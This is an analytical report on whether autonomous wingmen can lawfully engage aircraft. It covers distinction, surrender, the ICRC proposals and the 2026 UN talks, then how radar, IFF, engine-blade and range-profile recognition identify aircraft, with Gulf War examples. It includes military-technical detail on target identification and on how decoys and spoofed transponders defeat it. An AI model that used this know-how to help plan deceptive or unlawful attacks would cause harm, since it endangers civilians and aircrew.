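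Air and ground combat differ most when the ground target is a person. Fighters in civil wars often wear no uniform, and civilians may carry rifles for their own protection. Wood accepts that a machine cannot tell fighters from civilians when nobody is fighting, but adds that a human soldier cannot either. He concludes that both machine and soldier should hold fire until someone takes a direct part in hostilities. Direct participation can be hard to recognize, because even a lookout with a telephone may be taking part. This problem rarely arises in air combat, since few armed groups fly fighters and nobody attacks pilots separately from their aircraft.

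### Airliners and medical aircraft

A civil aircraft is a civilian object, and the 2009 manual requires particular care with airliners. A civil aircraft can become a military objective by attacking, carrying troops, refuelling military aircraft, gathering intelligence for the enemy, refusing orders to land or clearly resisting interception. Even then, the manual allows an attack on an airliner only if the attacker cannot divert it, has no other way to control it, and has a sufficiently grave reason. The expected civilian harm must not be excessive, an appropriate level of command must make the decision, and the attacker must give a warning when circumstances permit.

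A machine would struggle to judge several of these conditions. A crew that ignores an order to land may be hostile, tuned to the wrong frequency or dealing with a fire. However, an autonomous wingman allowed to attack only enemy military aircraft would just have to recognise an airliner, without deciding whether it had lost its protection. This restriction would hardly hamper an air force, because armies seldom fight from airliners, though they often fight from houses.

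Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a house, school or other normally civilian object is in military use must presume that it is not. The manual applies a similar presumption to airliners. These presumptions help less with an unknown radar contact, because the attacker does not yet know whether it is a normally civilian object. The duty to verify covers this case better because it applies to any target. American policy became more cautious in July 2023, when the *Law of War Manual* began directing commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

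Medical aircraft in flight have weaker protection than hospitals. A hospital keeps its protection unless someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy. A medical flight over enemy-held territory needs the enemy's prior agreement. If it has none, the enemy should order it to land and give it time to comply before attacking. Near the front line, a medical flight without prior agreement flies at its own risk, but the enemy must still respect any aircraft it recognises as medical.

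A medical aircraft may be a military helicopter or transport of the same type that an autonomous wingman would have orders to attack. It can identify itself with the red cross, a flashing blue light, radio messages and a transponder code. At long range, only the radio signals and the agreed flight plan help to identify it, so the wingman would need to receive those signals, and its software would need current information about agreed flights.

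Outside armed conflict, Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 agreement on civil aviation, covers airliners. States added the article after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and not to endanger the people aboard during an interception. It leaves rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, unchanged. Lawyers disagree about how far Article 3 bis applies during a war, because Article 89 of the convention preserves the belligerents' freedom of action. Article 3 bis matters most during peacetime patrols and in the first hours of a crisis.

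### Parachutes and surrender

Article 42 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress. This holds even if the pilot will land among friendly troops and could fly again the next day. If the pilot lands in enemy-held territory, the enemy must offer a chance to surrender before attacking, unless the pilot is plainly committing a hostile act. The article does not protect paratroopers on a combat jump.

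An air-to-air missile is unlikely to breach Article 42 of Additional Protocol I, which protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress, because the missile follows an aircraft and a parachutist is small and slow. Compliance is harder on the ground, where another autonomous weapon might find the same pilot an hour later and would have to recognise an attempt to surrender. The damaged aircraft has no special protection. According to a 1976 US Air Force legal pamphlet, pilots often pursue a crippled aircraft until it is destroyed because they cannot verify its condition or enforce a surrender.

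Someone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. Wood points out that the person surrendering must make this intention clear, so the attacker need not guess anyone's thoughts. A machine can recognise raised hands, a dropped weapon or a white flag. He adds that a pilot can signal surrender by waggling the aircraft's wings.

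A pilot can signal surrender by waggling the aircraft's wings only if the enemy is close enough to see it. Beyond visual range, the pilot would have to surrender by radio, and the 2009 manual recommends a common channel such as a distress frequency. It also accepts that a crew may have to bail out to show that it is surrendering. An autonomous wingman that cannot receive a surrender call could miss a valid surrender that a human pilot with a radio might accept. Its designers could fix this fairly easily by having it monitor the frequency and hold fire when it detects an offer. But an enemy could then use false offers to escape, so a person would probably have to judge them.

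Surrender is therefore rarer and harder in the air than on the ground, whether the attacker is a person or a machine. This somewhat strengthens the case for autonomous air combat, because replacing the attacking pilot with a machine removes a chance to surrender that seldom existed, though it does not make shooting down the enemy pilot more humane. Soldiers in a trench can raise their hands when a drone arrives, but this protects them only if its makers built it to respond.

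### Wood's claim that critics misread distinction

Critics such as Human Rights Watch argue that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. Wood replies that the rule of distinction governs how people use weapons, and that a hand grenade cannot tell them apart either. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes an excavator for a tank may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful beside a building site. Wood argues that in wars between regular armed forces, distinguishing targets is mostly a matter of recognising objects such as tanks and jet fighters.

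The weakest part of his argument is the claim that aircraft are an easy case because military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and have IFF. Fighters often cruise at about the speed of an airliner, many military tankers and patrol aircraft are modified airliners, and IFF cannot prove that an aircraft is an enemy.

Wood's most contentious example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. He supposes the target is important enough for up to 20 civilian deaths to be proportionate. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that using the drone is lawful, and even obligatory if it would achieve the objective with less harm. One objection is that the drone picks out civilians one by one. Wood answers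 that the person using the drone attacked the headquarters, and that the machine merely carries out a process.

This reasoning has some force when the choice is between the drone and the bomb, since refusing the drone would kill more civilians. It applies poorly to air combat, because the civilians in Wood's example are inside a military objective that a person has already identified. An airliner over the sea is surrounded only by airspace, which is not itself a military objective. A commander who sends out a wingman to hunt therefore cannot treat the loss of an airliner as incidental damage from an attack on that airspace. The commander needs good grounds to expect that the wingman will attack only military aircraft.

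Wood thinks that only people can carry out attacks, so his view also puts most of the legal burden on the moment of activation. He cites the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available when they decided. That information goes out of date faster in the air. Ten minutes after a commander checks the area, an airliner at 850 kilometres an hour may have travelled about 140 kilometres, while a bus at 60 kilometres an hour has travelled 10 kilometres and a bunker has not moved. If nobody reviews the decision after activation, a lawful search in the air has to be shorter than one on the ground, or the area around it emptier, to rest on equally good information.

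Wood is therefore right that distinction does not prohibit autonomous weapons as a class. But his argument does not support a general preference for using them in the air. It supports using weapons with predictable errors where those errors are unlikely to hit civilians, and an attack on a tank column in a desert may meet those conditions better than an attack on a fighter near an airline route.

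### Better sensing and stricter duties

Khachatryan starts with a pilot flying with a wingman such as Anduril's Fury, now the YFQ-44A. If the wingman flies ahead, draws fire and sends back sensor data, the pilot may gain a few seconds to check the target. Attackers are legally expected to act on reasonably available information, so better information raises the standard they must meet. A mistake that would be excusable in the confusion of an attack may be negligent if the pilot had a clearer picture and time to study it.

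Khachatryan calls this an accountability paradox, because equipment that makes the pilot's job easier also leaves the pilot with fewer excuses. The legal reasoning is persuasive, since Article 57 requires what is feasible, and that depends on the equipment. It is less certain that the equipment helps the pilot, because a wingman's data may be jammed, false or too much to read, and pilots tend to trust automated advice. Khachatryan himself wants air forces to prove the benefit in trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic, to repeat legal reviews after major software updates, and to keep tamper-evident records of what the pilot saw.

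His argument applies to both settings but may be stronger for ground strikes, where extra seconds let a pilot look for civilians near the target. In air-to-air combat, more time mainly helps the pilot decide whose aircraft the target is. The argument also supports a wingman that informs a human decision, but if the wingman chooses the target and fires by itself, the pilot has no extra seconds to use. Khachatryan notes that the duty to cancel an attack depends on a reliable way to override the machine, so a wingman that fights beyond radio contact would need some other way to stop itself when doubt arises.

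The stricter standard could still apply to the air force that sends out such a wingman. If the wingman's sensors can detect a transponder signal or the shape of an airliner, the air force would struggle to defend software that ignored them. This would limit how far rich countries, at least, could lawfully use crude autonomous weapons in the air.

### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Its representative Gisel told reporters that it does not seek to ban all such weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a legal position paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes banning weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and weapons that target humans directly.

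Other autonomous weapons would face limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use. Users could deploy them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and would have to be able to supervise and deactivate them. Since 2021, the ICRC has suggested limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

The proposal separates cases by target and surroundings, which is more exact than separating air from ground. It would allow an autonomous attack on a fighter over a closed stretch of ocean or on a missile battery in an empty desert, and forbid one on a fighter near an airline route or on a house that troops are using. The restriction to military objectives by nature would limit ground forces more, because they could no longer use autonomous weapons against a bridge or a lorry that the enemy is using.

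The hardest requirement to meet in the air is that no civilians be present. Someone has to know that no airliner will enter the search area, which may cover thousands of square kilometres, before the search ends. On the ground, this requirement almost always rules out autonomous engagement in cities but can allow it at isolated sites that people can check and keep under observation.

States have so far adopted none of this as law. In September 2026, their expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on elements for a possible instrument. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention, resulting in loss of life. The description does not distinguish between air and ground. The ICRC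 (2026) had urged states not to weaken or narrow it.

The group's working draft, the *Rolling Text* of December 2025, listed restrictions on target types, duration, area and number of engagements among the ways to keep autonomous weapons under control. But at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

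The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without deciding to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for a ban on weapons that directly target humans. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any limit on target types or settings agreed by 2028 will therefore need the consent of the countries building these weapons.

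### When only combatants can die

Even a lawful autonomous attack on an enemy fighter far out at sea, with no civilian at risk, is open to moral objection. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, killing even a combatant violates human dignity if no human has considered that person's death. The ICRC likewise appeals to the principles of humanity and public conscience. The experts' September text omitted an earlier reference to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

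One reason to treat aircrew differently is that the weapon targets the aircraft, and the pilot dies because of being inside it. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target humans directly seems to rest on this difference, because a weapon designed to detect fighters or tanks targets objects. The difference distinguishes infantry from the crews of vehicles, ships and aircraft, but not air targets from ground targets. The attacker also knows that a fighter usually has someone in it, and so can expect the attack to kill a person.

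A better argument is that replacing a soldier with a machine removes the chance of mercy. A soldier who catches an enemy bathing or asleep may decide not to shoot, although the law would usually permit it. Less is lost by replacing a fighter pilot who attacks from beyond visual range, because the pilot sees only a symbol on a screen and almost never learns anything about the person it represents. The same is true of gunners who shell a position 20 kilometres away, which suggests that distance matters more here than whether the target is in the air or on the ground.

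Supporters of the dignity objection can answer that mercy is only part of it. The pilot who fires at a symbol still knows that someone may die, can refuse, and has to live with the decision. A commander who activates a wingman also knows that someone may die, but only in a general way, and may never learn whom it killed. How much this difference matters depends on whether dignity requires a decision about each target or only a responsible decision to begin the attack. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised human soldier, and pilots who fire on a computer's label under time pressure do not fit that ideal well.

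### Uncrewed targets

If the target is itself an uncrewed aircraft, the objection about dignity mostly disappears, because nobody is aboard. Governments treat such losses as less serious. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off retaliatory strikes because an estimated 150 deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades with few moral complaints.

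The description that states agreed in September 2026 depends on whether a weapon can cause loss of life, so a system that could only shoot down small drones may fall outside it. A wingman with ordinary air-to-air missiles would remain inside it even on a mission against drones, because it would still be capable of killing people.

The attacker also has to know that nobody is aboard, because a wingman that mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone would kill a person under a rule its programmers wrote for uncrewed aircraft. China has converted old J-6 fighters into drones, and the US Air Force flies uncrewed F-16s as targets, so a crewed fighter and an uncrewed one can have the same outline and radar echo. Purpose-built drones are easier to tell apart from crewed aircraft, though a large one may resemble a light aircraft.

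Uncrewed targets also exist on the ground, such as robotic vehicles and unattended radars, but people are more likely to be near them because crews come to refuel, repair and reload them. A drone at 30,000 feet has nobody near it and, if it is over the sea, nobody below it either. This makes it the clearest case for autonomous engagement in either setting, provided the attacker can be sure what it is.

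## Identifying an aircraft beyond visual range

A fighter's radar measures a distant aircraft's position, speed and direction of flight. To justify a shot, the crew or the computer also has to work out the aircraft's type, which side is flying it and what it is there to do. No single sensor measures all of this, so combat identification combines several kinds of evidence. An autonomous wingman would have to rely on the same evidence as a pilot.

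### Coded replies

In an identification friend or foe (IFF) exchange, a fighter, a radar aircraft or a ground station sends a query, and a working transponder with the right code answers automatically. Modern military sets encrypt the exchange, and their users change the keys regularly, so a valid reply is hard for an enemy to fake. The computer uses the reply's delay and direction to estimate where it came from and match it to a radar contact, but it may choose the wrong contact if two aircraft are close together.

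A valid IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed or taken battle damage, the crew may have loaded the previous day's key, or the wing may block the antenna during a turn. Crews over enemy territory sometimes switch the transponder off because the enemy can detect its replies. Allies may also have incompatible equipment. Armed forces have shot down their own aircraft despite having IFF.

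An airliner has no military keys, so, like an enemy bomber, it does not answer an encrypted question. A missing military reply therefore does not help distinguish the two.

Airliners carry civil transponders, which grew out of IFF. The simplest reply is a four-digit code that air traffic controllers assign to a flight. Each digit runs from 0 to 7, which allows only 4,096 codes, so controllers have to reuse them. More advanced replies add the aircraft's height and a 24-bit address, which has about 16.8 million possible values, enough to give every aircraft its own. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-navigation position without being queried.

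A civil transponder reply that matches a known flight is good evidence of an airliner. But these signals are not encrypted, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. Military aircraft also use four-digit codes in civil airspace, so a code alone does not show that an aircraft is civilian. Civil flights can have a failed transponder, a mistyped code or a false position from satellite-navigation interference, and some light aircraft carry no transponder at all.

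Programmers could program an autonomous wingman to hold fire whenever a contact gives a plausible civil reply. This would protect most airliners but let an enemy with a false code come closer. The law of war forbids posing as a civilian in order to attack, which is called perfidy, but an enemy who knew about the hold-fire rule might still try it. Before the flight, a person has to choose the rule and decide how much danger to their own forces to accept in order to protect passengers.

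### Flight plans, corridors and points of origin

A flight plan lists an aircraft's route, height and expected times. Air defence staff compare it with radar tracks, and a good match can explain a contact whose transponder has failed. But an airliner that leaves 20 minutes late and cruises at 850 kilometres an hour is about 280 kilometres behind its planned position, and a detour around a thunderstorm takes it off its planned route. The plan also has to reach whoever controls the weapons, which is least likely across a hostile border or just after an airspace closure has forced dozens of flights to turn around.

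Air forces set aside corridors for their own aircraft, with fixed heights, speeds and times, so that returning crews can identify themselves by how they fly. Similarly, following a civil airway is evidence that an aircraft is an airliner. An aircraft on one of these routes is more likely to be harmless, but one that is off them is not necessarily hostile. A crew with battle damage or little fuel may take the shortest way home. An enemy can also use the corridor, as German night fighters did in the Second World War when they followed British bombers home.

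Point of origin can be much stronger evidence. If a radar aircraft sees a contact leave a runway that only the enemy's air force uses, and then tracks it without a break, the crew has good reason to think it is an enemy aircraft, even if it stays silent and its type is unknown. The usual weakness is a break in tracking. Hills hide low-flying aircraft, and when two tracks cross, the computer may swap their labels. Origin is also weaker evidence when an airfield serves both airliners and fighters, as many do. A track that first appears in mid-air over enemy territory is weaker still, because a friendly bomber on its way home comes from the same direction.

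Controllers have separate code words for these findings. The 132nd Virtual Wing's *AWACS Special Instructions (SPINS)*, an unofficial glossary by a flight-simulation group, imitates the real terms. "Outlaw" means that a contact came from a known enemy area or airfield, and "spades" means that it gave none of the required IFF replies. "Hostile" means that it has met all the criteria in the rules of engagement and that crews may fire. Under these definitions, a missing reply can count as evidence without giving crews permission to fire.

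### Behaviour and radio emissions

A radar track records an aircraft's speed, height, climb and turns, which can rule out some types of aircraft. An aircraft flying at one and a half times the speed of sound is not an airliner, but a fighter can fly at an airliner's speed and height.

Intent is harder to infer, because an aircraft that descends towards a warship may be attacking, landing at a nearby airport or losing cabin pressure. Observers can also misread the track itself, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did with an airliner in 1988. Software would probably read height and speed more reliably than a frightened crew, but it would have the same trouble working out why an aircraft was descending.

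Radio emissions give better evidence of an aircraft's type. A receiver measures a radar signal's frequency, the length and spacing of its pulses, and how its beam sweeps. A computer then compares these measurements with a library of known radars. If only one type of fighter carries that radar, the match identifies the type, often at a greater distance than the receiving aircraft's own radar could detect the fighter.

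A single receiver measures a signal's direction well but the distance to its source poorly. At 100 kilometres, an error of one degree puts the source about 1.7 kilometres to one side, so the computer may attach the signal to the wrong aircraft in a formation. Modern radars can change their signals, decoys can copy them, and a pilot can leave the radar off and use information from other aircraft. A contact that emits nothing might therefore be a stealthy enemy or a light aircraft without a radar. Even a correct match identifies only the equipment, not its owner, since countries export radars to states that later fight each other or switch sides.

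### Engine blades and range profiles

Non-cooperative target recognition does not depend on any signal sent by the aircraft. One method uses the engine, where each passing fan or compressor blade slightly changes the radar echo. These changes occur at a rate equal to the number of blades multiplied by the number of rotations per second, so 30 blades turning at 150 rotations per second make the echo fluctuate 4,500 times a second. When a computer separates the echo into its frequencies, extra lines appear 4,500 hertz above and below the line from the airframe.

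That number alone is ambiguous, because 36 blades at 125 rotations per second also give 4,500. But blades are never perfectly identical, so a sensitive radar may also pick up fainter lines spaced at the rotation rate. If these are 150 hertz apart, dividing 4,500 by 150 gives 30 blades. To separate these lines, the radar has to observe the aircraft for at least 1/150 of a second or so, about seven milliseconds.

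The method works only when radar waves reach the engine blades and return, usually when the radar is almost directly ahead of or behind the aircraft. Curved air intakes, common on stealth aircraft, hide the blades. Different aircraft can also share an engine. The F-15 and F-16 both use versions of the F100. The Boeing 737 airliner and the P-8 naval patrol aircraft derived from it use engines from the same CFM56 family.

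A second method measures the aircraft's structure along the radar's line of sight. Parts that reflect strongly, such as the nose, the intakes and the tail, send back separate echoes if they are far enough apart. The echo from a part *d* farther away arrives 2*d*/*c* later, where *c* is the speed of light, because the signal travels the extra distance twice. A radar with bandwidth *B*, the range of frequencies in its signal, can separate echoes that arrive at least about 1/*B* apart. Setting the two times equal gives the smallest separation it can resolve, *d* = *c*/(2*B*).

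A bandwidth of 50 megahertz therefore resolves 3 metres, and 400 megahertz resolves about 38 centimetres. Engineers call the resulting graph of echo strength against distance a high-resolution range profile. At 3 metres, an F-16 facing the radar covers about five points on the graph. At 38 centimetres it covers about 40, which gives far more detail to compare with a library.

### Viewing angle

An aircraft's radar profile changes greatly with viewing angle. It runs from nose to tail when seen from the front and from wingtip to wingtip when seen from the side. Even a small turn changes which parts are at the same distance from the radar, and the echoes from those parts may reinforce or cancel each other. Because the radar compresses a solid object into a single line, two different aircraft can produce similar profiles at some angles.

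Much of the recent work on this problem uses ships and vehicles. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, tested recognition software on two sets of ships and one of military vehicles, with and without the viewing angle as an input. Including the angle raised accuracy by about 7 per cent on average. The best software identified the right ship out of 100 of similar sizes from a single range profile 64 per cent of the time without the angle and 74 per cent with it.

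In practice, the radar has to estimate the angle from the target's track. Brient and colleagues did this for ships with a median error of about 5 degrees, and the estimates preserved much of the benefit. Combining several profiles of the same ship from different angles helped further. Fighters are harder because they can turn many degrees in a second and their noses do not always point where they are going. A fighter may also fly straight towards the radar, showing it almost the same angle throughout the approach.

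An enemy can also exploit the method. *P-SER* (Wang, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes how groups of reflectors produce a few strong peaks that software may mistake for a ship. The paper's method reduces the confusion by checking what kind of surface probably caused each peak. Decoys that imitate aircraft pose a similar problem, although their reflectors have to fit into something that flies.

### Aircraft missing from the library

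Recognition software compares a radar echo with those of aircraft types it has on file. The simplest software always picks one of these types, so it mislabels any aircraft whose type is not on file. Better software can label an aircraft "unknown", but its designers have to decide how close a match must be. A stricter threshold rejects more aircraft of unfamiliar types, but also more aircraft whose types are on file.

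Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Open Set HRRP Recognition Using Adaptive Learning with Enclosed Decision Boundaries* that a complete library of radar echoes is hard to build for non-cooperative aircraft, and that older methods tend to misjudge unknown ones. Air forces cannot arrange for an enemy's new fighter to fly past their radars at every angle. They can simulate its echo from drawings and photographs, but errors in the model carry over into the library. New weapons, fuel tanks and repairs also change the echo of a type already in the library.

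Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant recent test, in *A Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition Method for Radar Target HRRP*. They simulated echoes from 15 kinds of airborne target and trained a network on eight of them. The other seven were the F-16, the B-52 bomber, the KC-46 tanker, an electronic warfare aircraft, an early-warning aircraft, a Tomahawk cruise missile and a towed decoy. In each trial the network received five or ten examples of five of these types, then had to recognise those five and reject the other two.

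With ten examples per type, the method named known types correctly 96.6 per cent of the time. It handled unknown types much less well. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the known echoes, it also accepted 23 per cent of the unknown ones as known. The four other methods in the comparison did worse, accepting between 47 and 78 per cent.

The result depended heavily on which types were unknown. When they were the decoy and the cruise missile, which resemble an F-16 at some angles, the network wrongly accepted 19 per cent of them after five examples and 7 per cent after ten. In the five-example trial, one rival method accepted 13 per cent and another 96 per cent. An air force could not rely on any of these figures for an aircraft its engineers had not thought to test.

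Jamming also makes identification harder. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a jammer that records slices of a radar pulse and sends them back, which creates false targets and distorts the profile. The data included measured echoes from five airliner types and simulated echoes from six military types, among them the F-16, the F-22 and the B-2. On the airliners, the paper's method was 97.3 per cent accurate under jamming settings that had appeared in training and 89.0 per cent accurate under new ones, where rival methods fell to between 72 and 82 per cent.

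| Experiment | Aircraft | Accuracy on known types | Unknown types accepted as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 5 examples per type | Simulated, 5 known and 2 unknown | 95.0% | 28.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, 10 examples per type | Simulated, 5 known and 2 unknown | 96.6% | 22.9% |
| Sun and colleagues, familiar jamming | Measured, 5 airliner types | 97.3% | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues, new jamming | Measured, 5 airliner types | 89.0% | Not tested |
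| Sun and colleagues, new jamming | Simulated, 6 military types | 84.3% | Not tested |

These percentages do not measure how often a fighter would misidentify an aircraft in combat. A radar can collect many profiles of one contact, though profiles from nearly the same angle may repeat the same mistake, and most crews would have other evidence as well. Public measurements also cover few aircraft. *Variational Temporal Deep Generative Model for Radar HRRP Target Recognition* (2020) used a well-known set of just three: a 36-metre Yak-42 airliner, a 24-metre An-26 propeller transport and a 14-metre Cessna Citation business jet. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025) apparently used measured data from the same three and simulated data for types such as the F-15 and F-18. Separating a small business jet from an airliner is much easier than separating two fighters of similar size.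 Air forces keep their measurements of real fighters, and their error rates, secret.

The experiments suggest that computing speed is no longer the main obstacle. Xu and colleagues ran their network on a small embedded chip, which took 2.2 milliseconds per profile and used little more than two watts. Such a chip would fit easily in a wingman or even a missile. A wingman is more likely to be delayed by waiting for a useful viewing angle or a second source of evidence than by its computer.

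### From type to owner and purpose

Correctly identifying an aircraft's type does not establish who is flying it. Russia and Ukraine both fly MiG-29s and Su-27s, so in that war the type is often not enough to tell which side an aircraft belongs to. In 1991, Iraq and France both had Mirage F1s, and French commanders kept theirs out of the first days of the air campaign to avoid confusion.

Some military aircraft are also modified civil ones. The EA-37B, the electronic warfare aircraft in the test by Xu and colleagues, is a converted Gulfstream business jet, and the KC-46 is a version of the Boeing 767 airliner. Antennas and refuelling equipment alter their radar echoes somewhat, but software trained only on the military version might well misidentify the civil version as the military one. The danger is greatest with a weapon used against tankers and radar aircraft, which air forces consider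 among the most valuable airborne targets.

An aircraft's type also does not establish why it is there. An enemy fighter may be attacking, fleeing or carrying a pilot who wants to defect. During a war, an enemy fighter is usually a lawful target whatever its pilot intends, so purpose matters less once its type and side are certain. Purpose matters a great deal in a crisis before a war, because the same fighter on the same course may be on a routine patrol.

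### Long-range cameras

Cameras can show an aircraft's outline well before a pilot could recognise it with the naked eye. The US Navy's F-14 carried a television camera with a telephoto lens, and newer fighters carry infrared sensors that also work at night. A clear picture may identify the aircraft's type and, at shorter distances, may show weapons or markings. Radar jamming does not affect these sensors because they do not use radio waves.

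Optics limit the range at which a camera can identify an aircraft. The smallest angle a lens can resolve is about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the lens. For infrared light with a wavelength of 4 micrometres, a lens 10 centimetres wide can resolve details about 2.4 metres across at 50 kilometres. At that distance, an Airbus A320 seen from the side would be about 15 resolvable points long, and an F-16 about six. From the front, the F-16 would be about four points wide, which is enough to detect it but hardly enough to identify it.

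Haze, air turbulence and vibration make real pictures worse than this, and cloud can block the view completely. Visible light gives finer detail because its wavelength is shorter, but it needs daylight. National markings are too small to read at such distances. A camera can therefore often prevent the worst mistake, which is mistaking an airliner for a fighter and shooting at it, but it does little to distinguish two fighters of the same type.

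### How much a positive result is worth

Suppose a test flags 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others. The probability that a flagged aircraft is hostile depends on what share of all contacts are hostile, so it is not necessarily 99 per cent.

If 5 per cent of 10,000 contacts are hostile, the test flags 495 of the 500 hostile aircraft and 1 per cent of the other 9,500, which is 95. About 84 per cent of the 590 flagged aircraft are therefore hostile, and roughly one in six is a friend or a civilian. If 90 per cent of the contacts are hostile, the test flags 8,910 hostile aircraft and only 10 others, so about 99.9 per cent of the flagged aircraft are hostile.

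By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an aircraft is hostile after a test flags it equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the test flags hostile aircraft divided by the rate at which it flags others. Here the ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99. Starting odds of 1 to 19 become 99 to 19, or about 5.2 to 1, which is again 84 per cent. A missing military IFF reply has a likelihood ratio of 1 between bombers and airliners, because neither can answer, so it does not change the odds between them.

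Software that calculates its confidence in a target's identity needs a starting estimate of how likely any contact is to be hostile. If its designers assumed a war in which 90 per cent of contacts were hostile, and an air force then used it during a crisis in which only 5 per cent were, the software would report 99.9 per cent confidence in labels that were right 84 per cent of the time, even with its sensors working perfectly. Closing the airspace to airliners and keeping friendly aircraft out of an area raise the share of contacts that are hostile before any sensor is switched on, which is partly why long-range shots are easier to justify in a cleared zone.

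A second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose it is equally accurate and the rules require both tests to flag the aircraft. If 5 per cent of contacts are hostile, the second test also flags about 490 of the 495 hostile aircraft flagged by the first, but only about one of the 95 others. The chance that an aircraft flagged by both tests is hostile is 99.8 per cent, up from 84 per cent with one test. However, requiring both tests misses about 10 of the 500 hostile aircraft, where one test would have missed 5.

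Real tests often fail together. An electrical fault can disable a friendly aircraft's transponder and its radio at once, so the second missing reply adds little evidence to the first. Suppose that half of the 95 false alarms have a cause that also makes the second test fail. About 48 then remain, and when both tests flag an aircraft, they are right only 91 per cent of the time. If all 95 have such a cause, the second test removes none of them.

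| Evidence, when 5% of contacts are hostile | Others wrongly flagged, of 9,500 | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 84% |
| Two tests, half of the errors shared | About 48 | 91% |
| Two independent tests | About 1 | 99.8% |

Two identification tests work best together when they use different sources of evidence. A radar aircraft that has tracked a contact from an enemy runway and a fighter that recognises the contact's engine are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, whereas two programs that analyse the same distorted echo may well be. Similarly, a pilot's approval is an independent second test only if the pilot has evidence that the computer lacks, such as a distress call heard over the radio.

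### Identification in the 1991 Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's main difficulty was that most aircraft in the sky were its own. The US Air Force alone flew more than 65,000 sorties, according to an Air Force white paper that PBS reproduces. If, for illustration, transponders had not replied on 1 per cent of those sorties, 650 friendly flights would have gone unidentified by transponder. The coalition shot down about 40 Iraqi aircraft during the war. Iraq flew more sorties than that, but shooting at every aircraft that did not reply would still have put many friendly crews at risk.

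The rules for firing beyond visual range therefore generally required two independent kinds of electronic evidence: the lack of a friendly IFF reply and a positive sign that the aircraft was Iraqi, such as recognition of its type by radar. The Air Force's F-15C could collect both by itself. Navy fighters generally could not, so their crews had to rely on a radar aircraft for the missing evidence, and the rules caused friction between the two services.

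Radar aircraft helped most by observing take-offs. The US Air Force sent about two dozen E-3s, converted Boeing 707s with a large rotating radar, and their crews directed fighters towards Iraqi aircraft soon after take-off. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Voices From the War*, an E-3 pilot says that once Iraqi aircraft showed up and a fighter could reach them, "they're gone". Tracking an aircraft continuously from an Iraqi runway also showed whose it was, which recognising it on radar as a Mirage could not.

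Totals for air-to-air kills differ, even though the war is unusually well documented and the official Gulf War Air Power Survey includes a full volume of data, *A Statistical Compendium and Chronology* (1993). The white paper gives 35 kills, including 31 by the Air Force, while a later U.S. Air Force history gives 39, including 35 by F-15 pilots. Another tally gives 41. The differences probably come from helicopters, aircraft shot down after the ceasefire and claims that analysts confirmed later.

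Of the 41 kills in the tally, 16, or about 39 per cent, came from missiles fired beyond visual range. In the Vietnam War and the Arab-Israeli wars between 1965 and 1982, only 4 of 528 kills came from such shots, partly because pilots were reluctant to fire at aircraft they could not identify. They took only 61 such shots in those wars. Results improved in 1991 partly because missiles were better and hardly any Iraqi pilots tried to evade them. But the shots also depended on radar aircraft and on recognition equipment that earlier fighters had lacked.

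Stillion's *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (2015), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, covers more than 1,450 air-to-air victories since 1965. Stillion treats the growth of long-range combat as part of a lasting change, and concludes that progress in sensors, weapons and communications may have transformed air combat and may be making speed and agility less valuable. The data come from the Air Combat Information Group, according to Andreetti's *Trends in air-to-air combat, implications for future air superiority* (2015), a review for the French air force's research centre.

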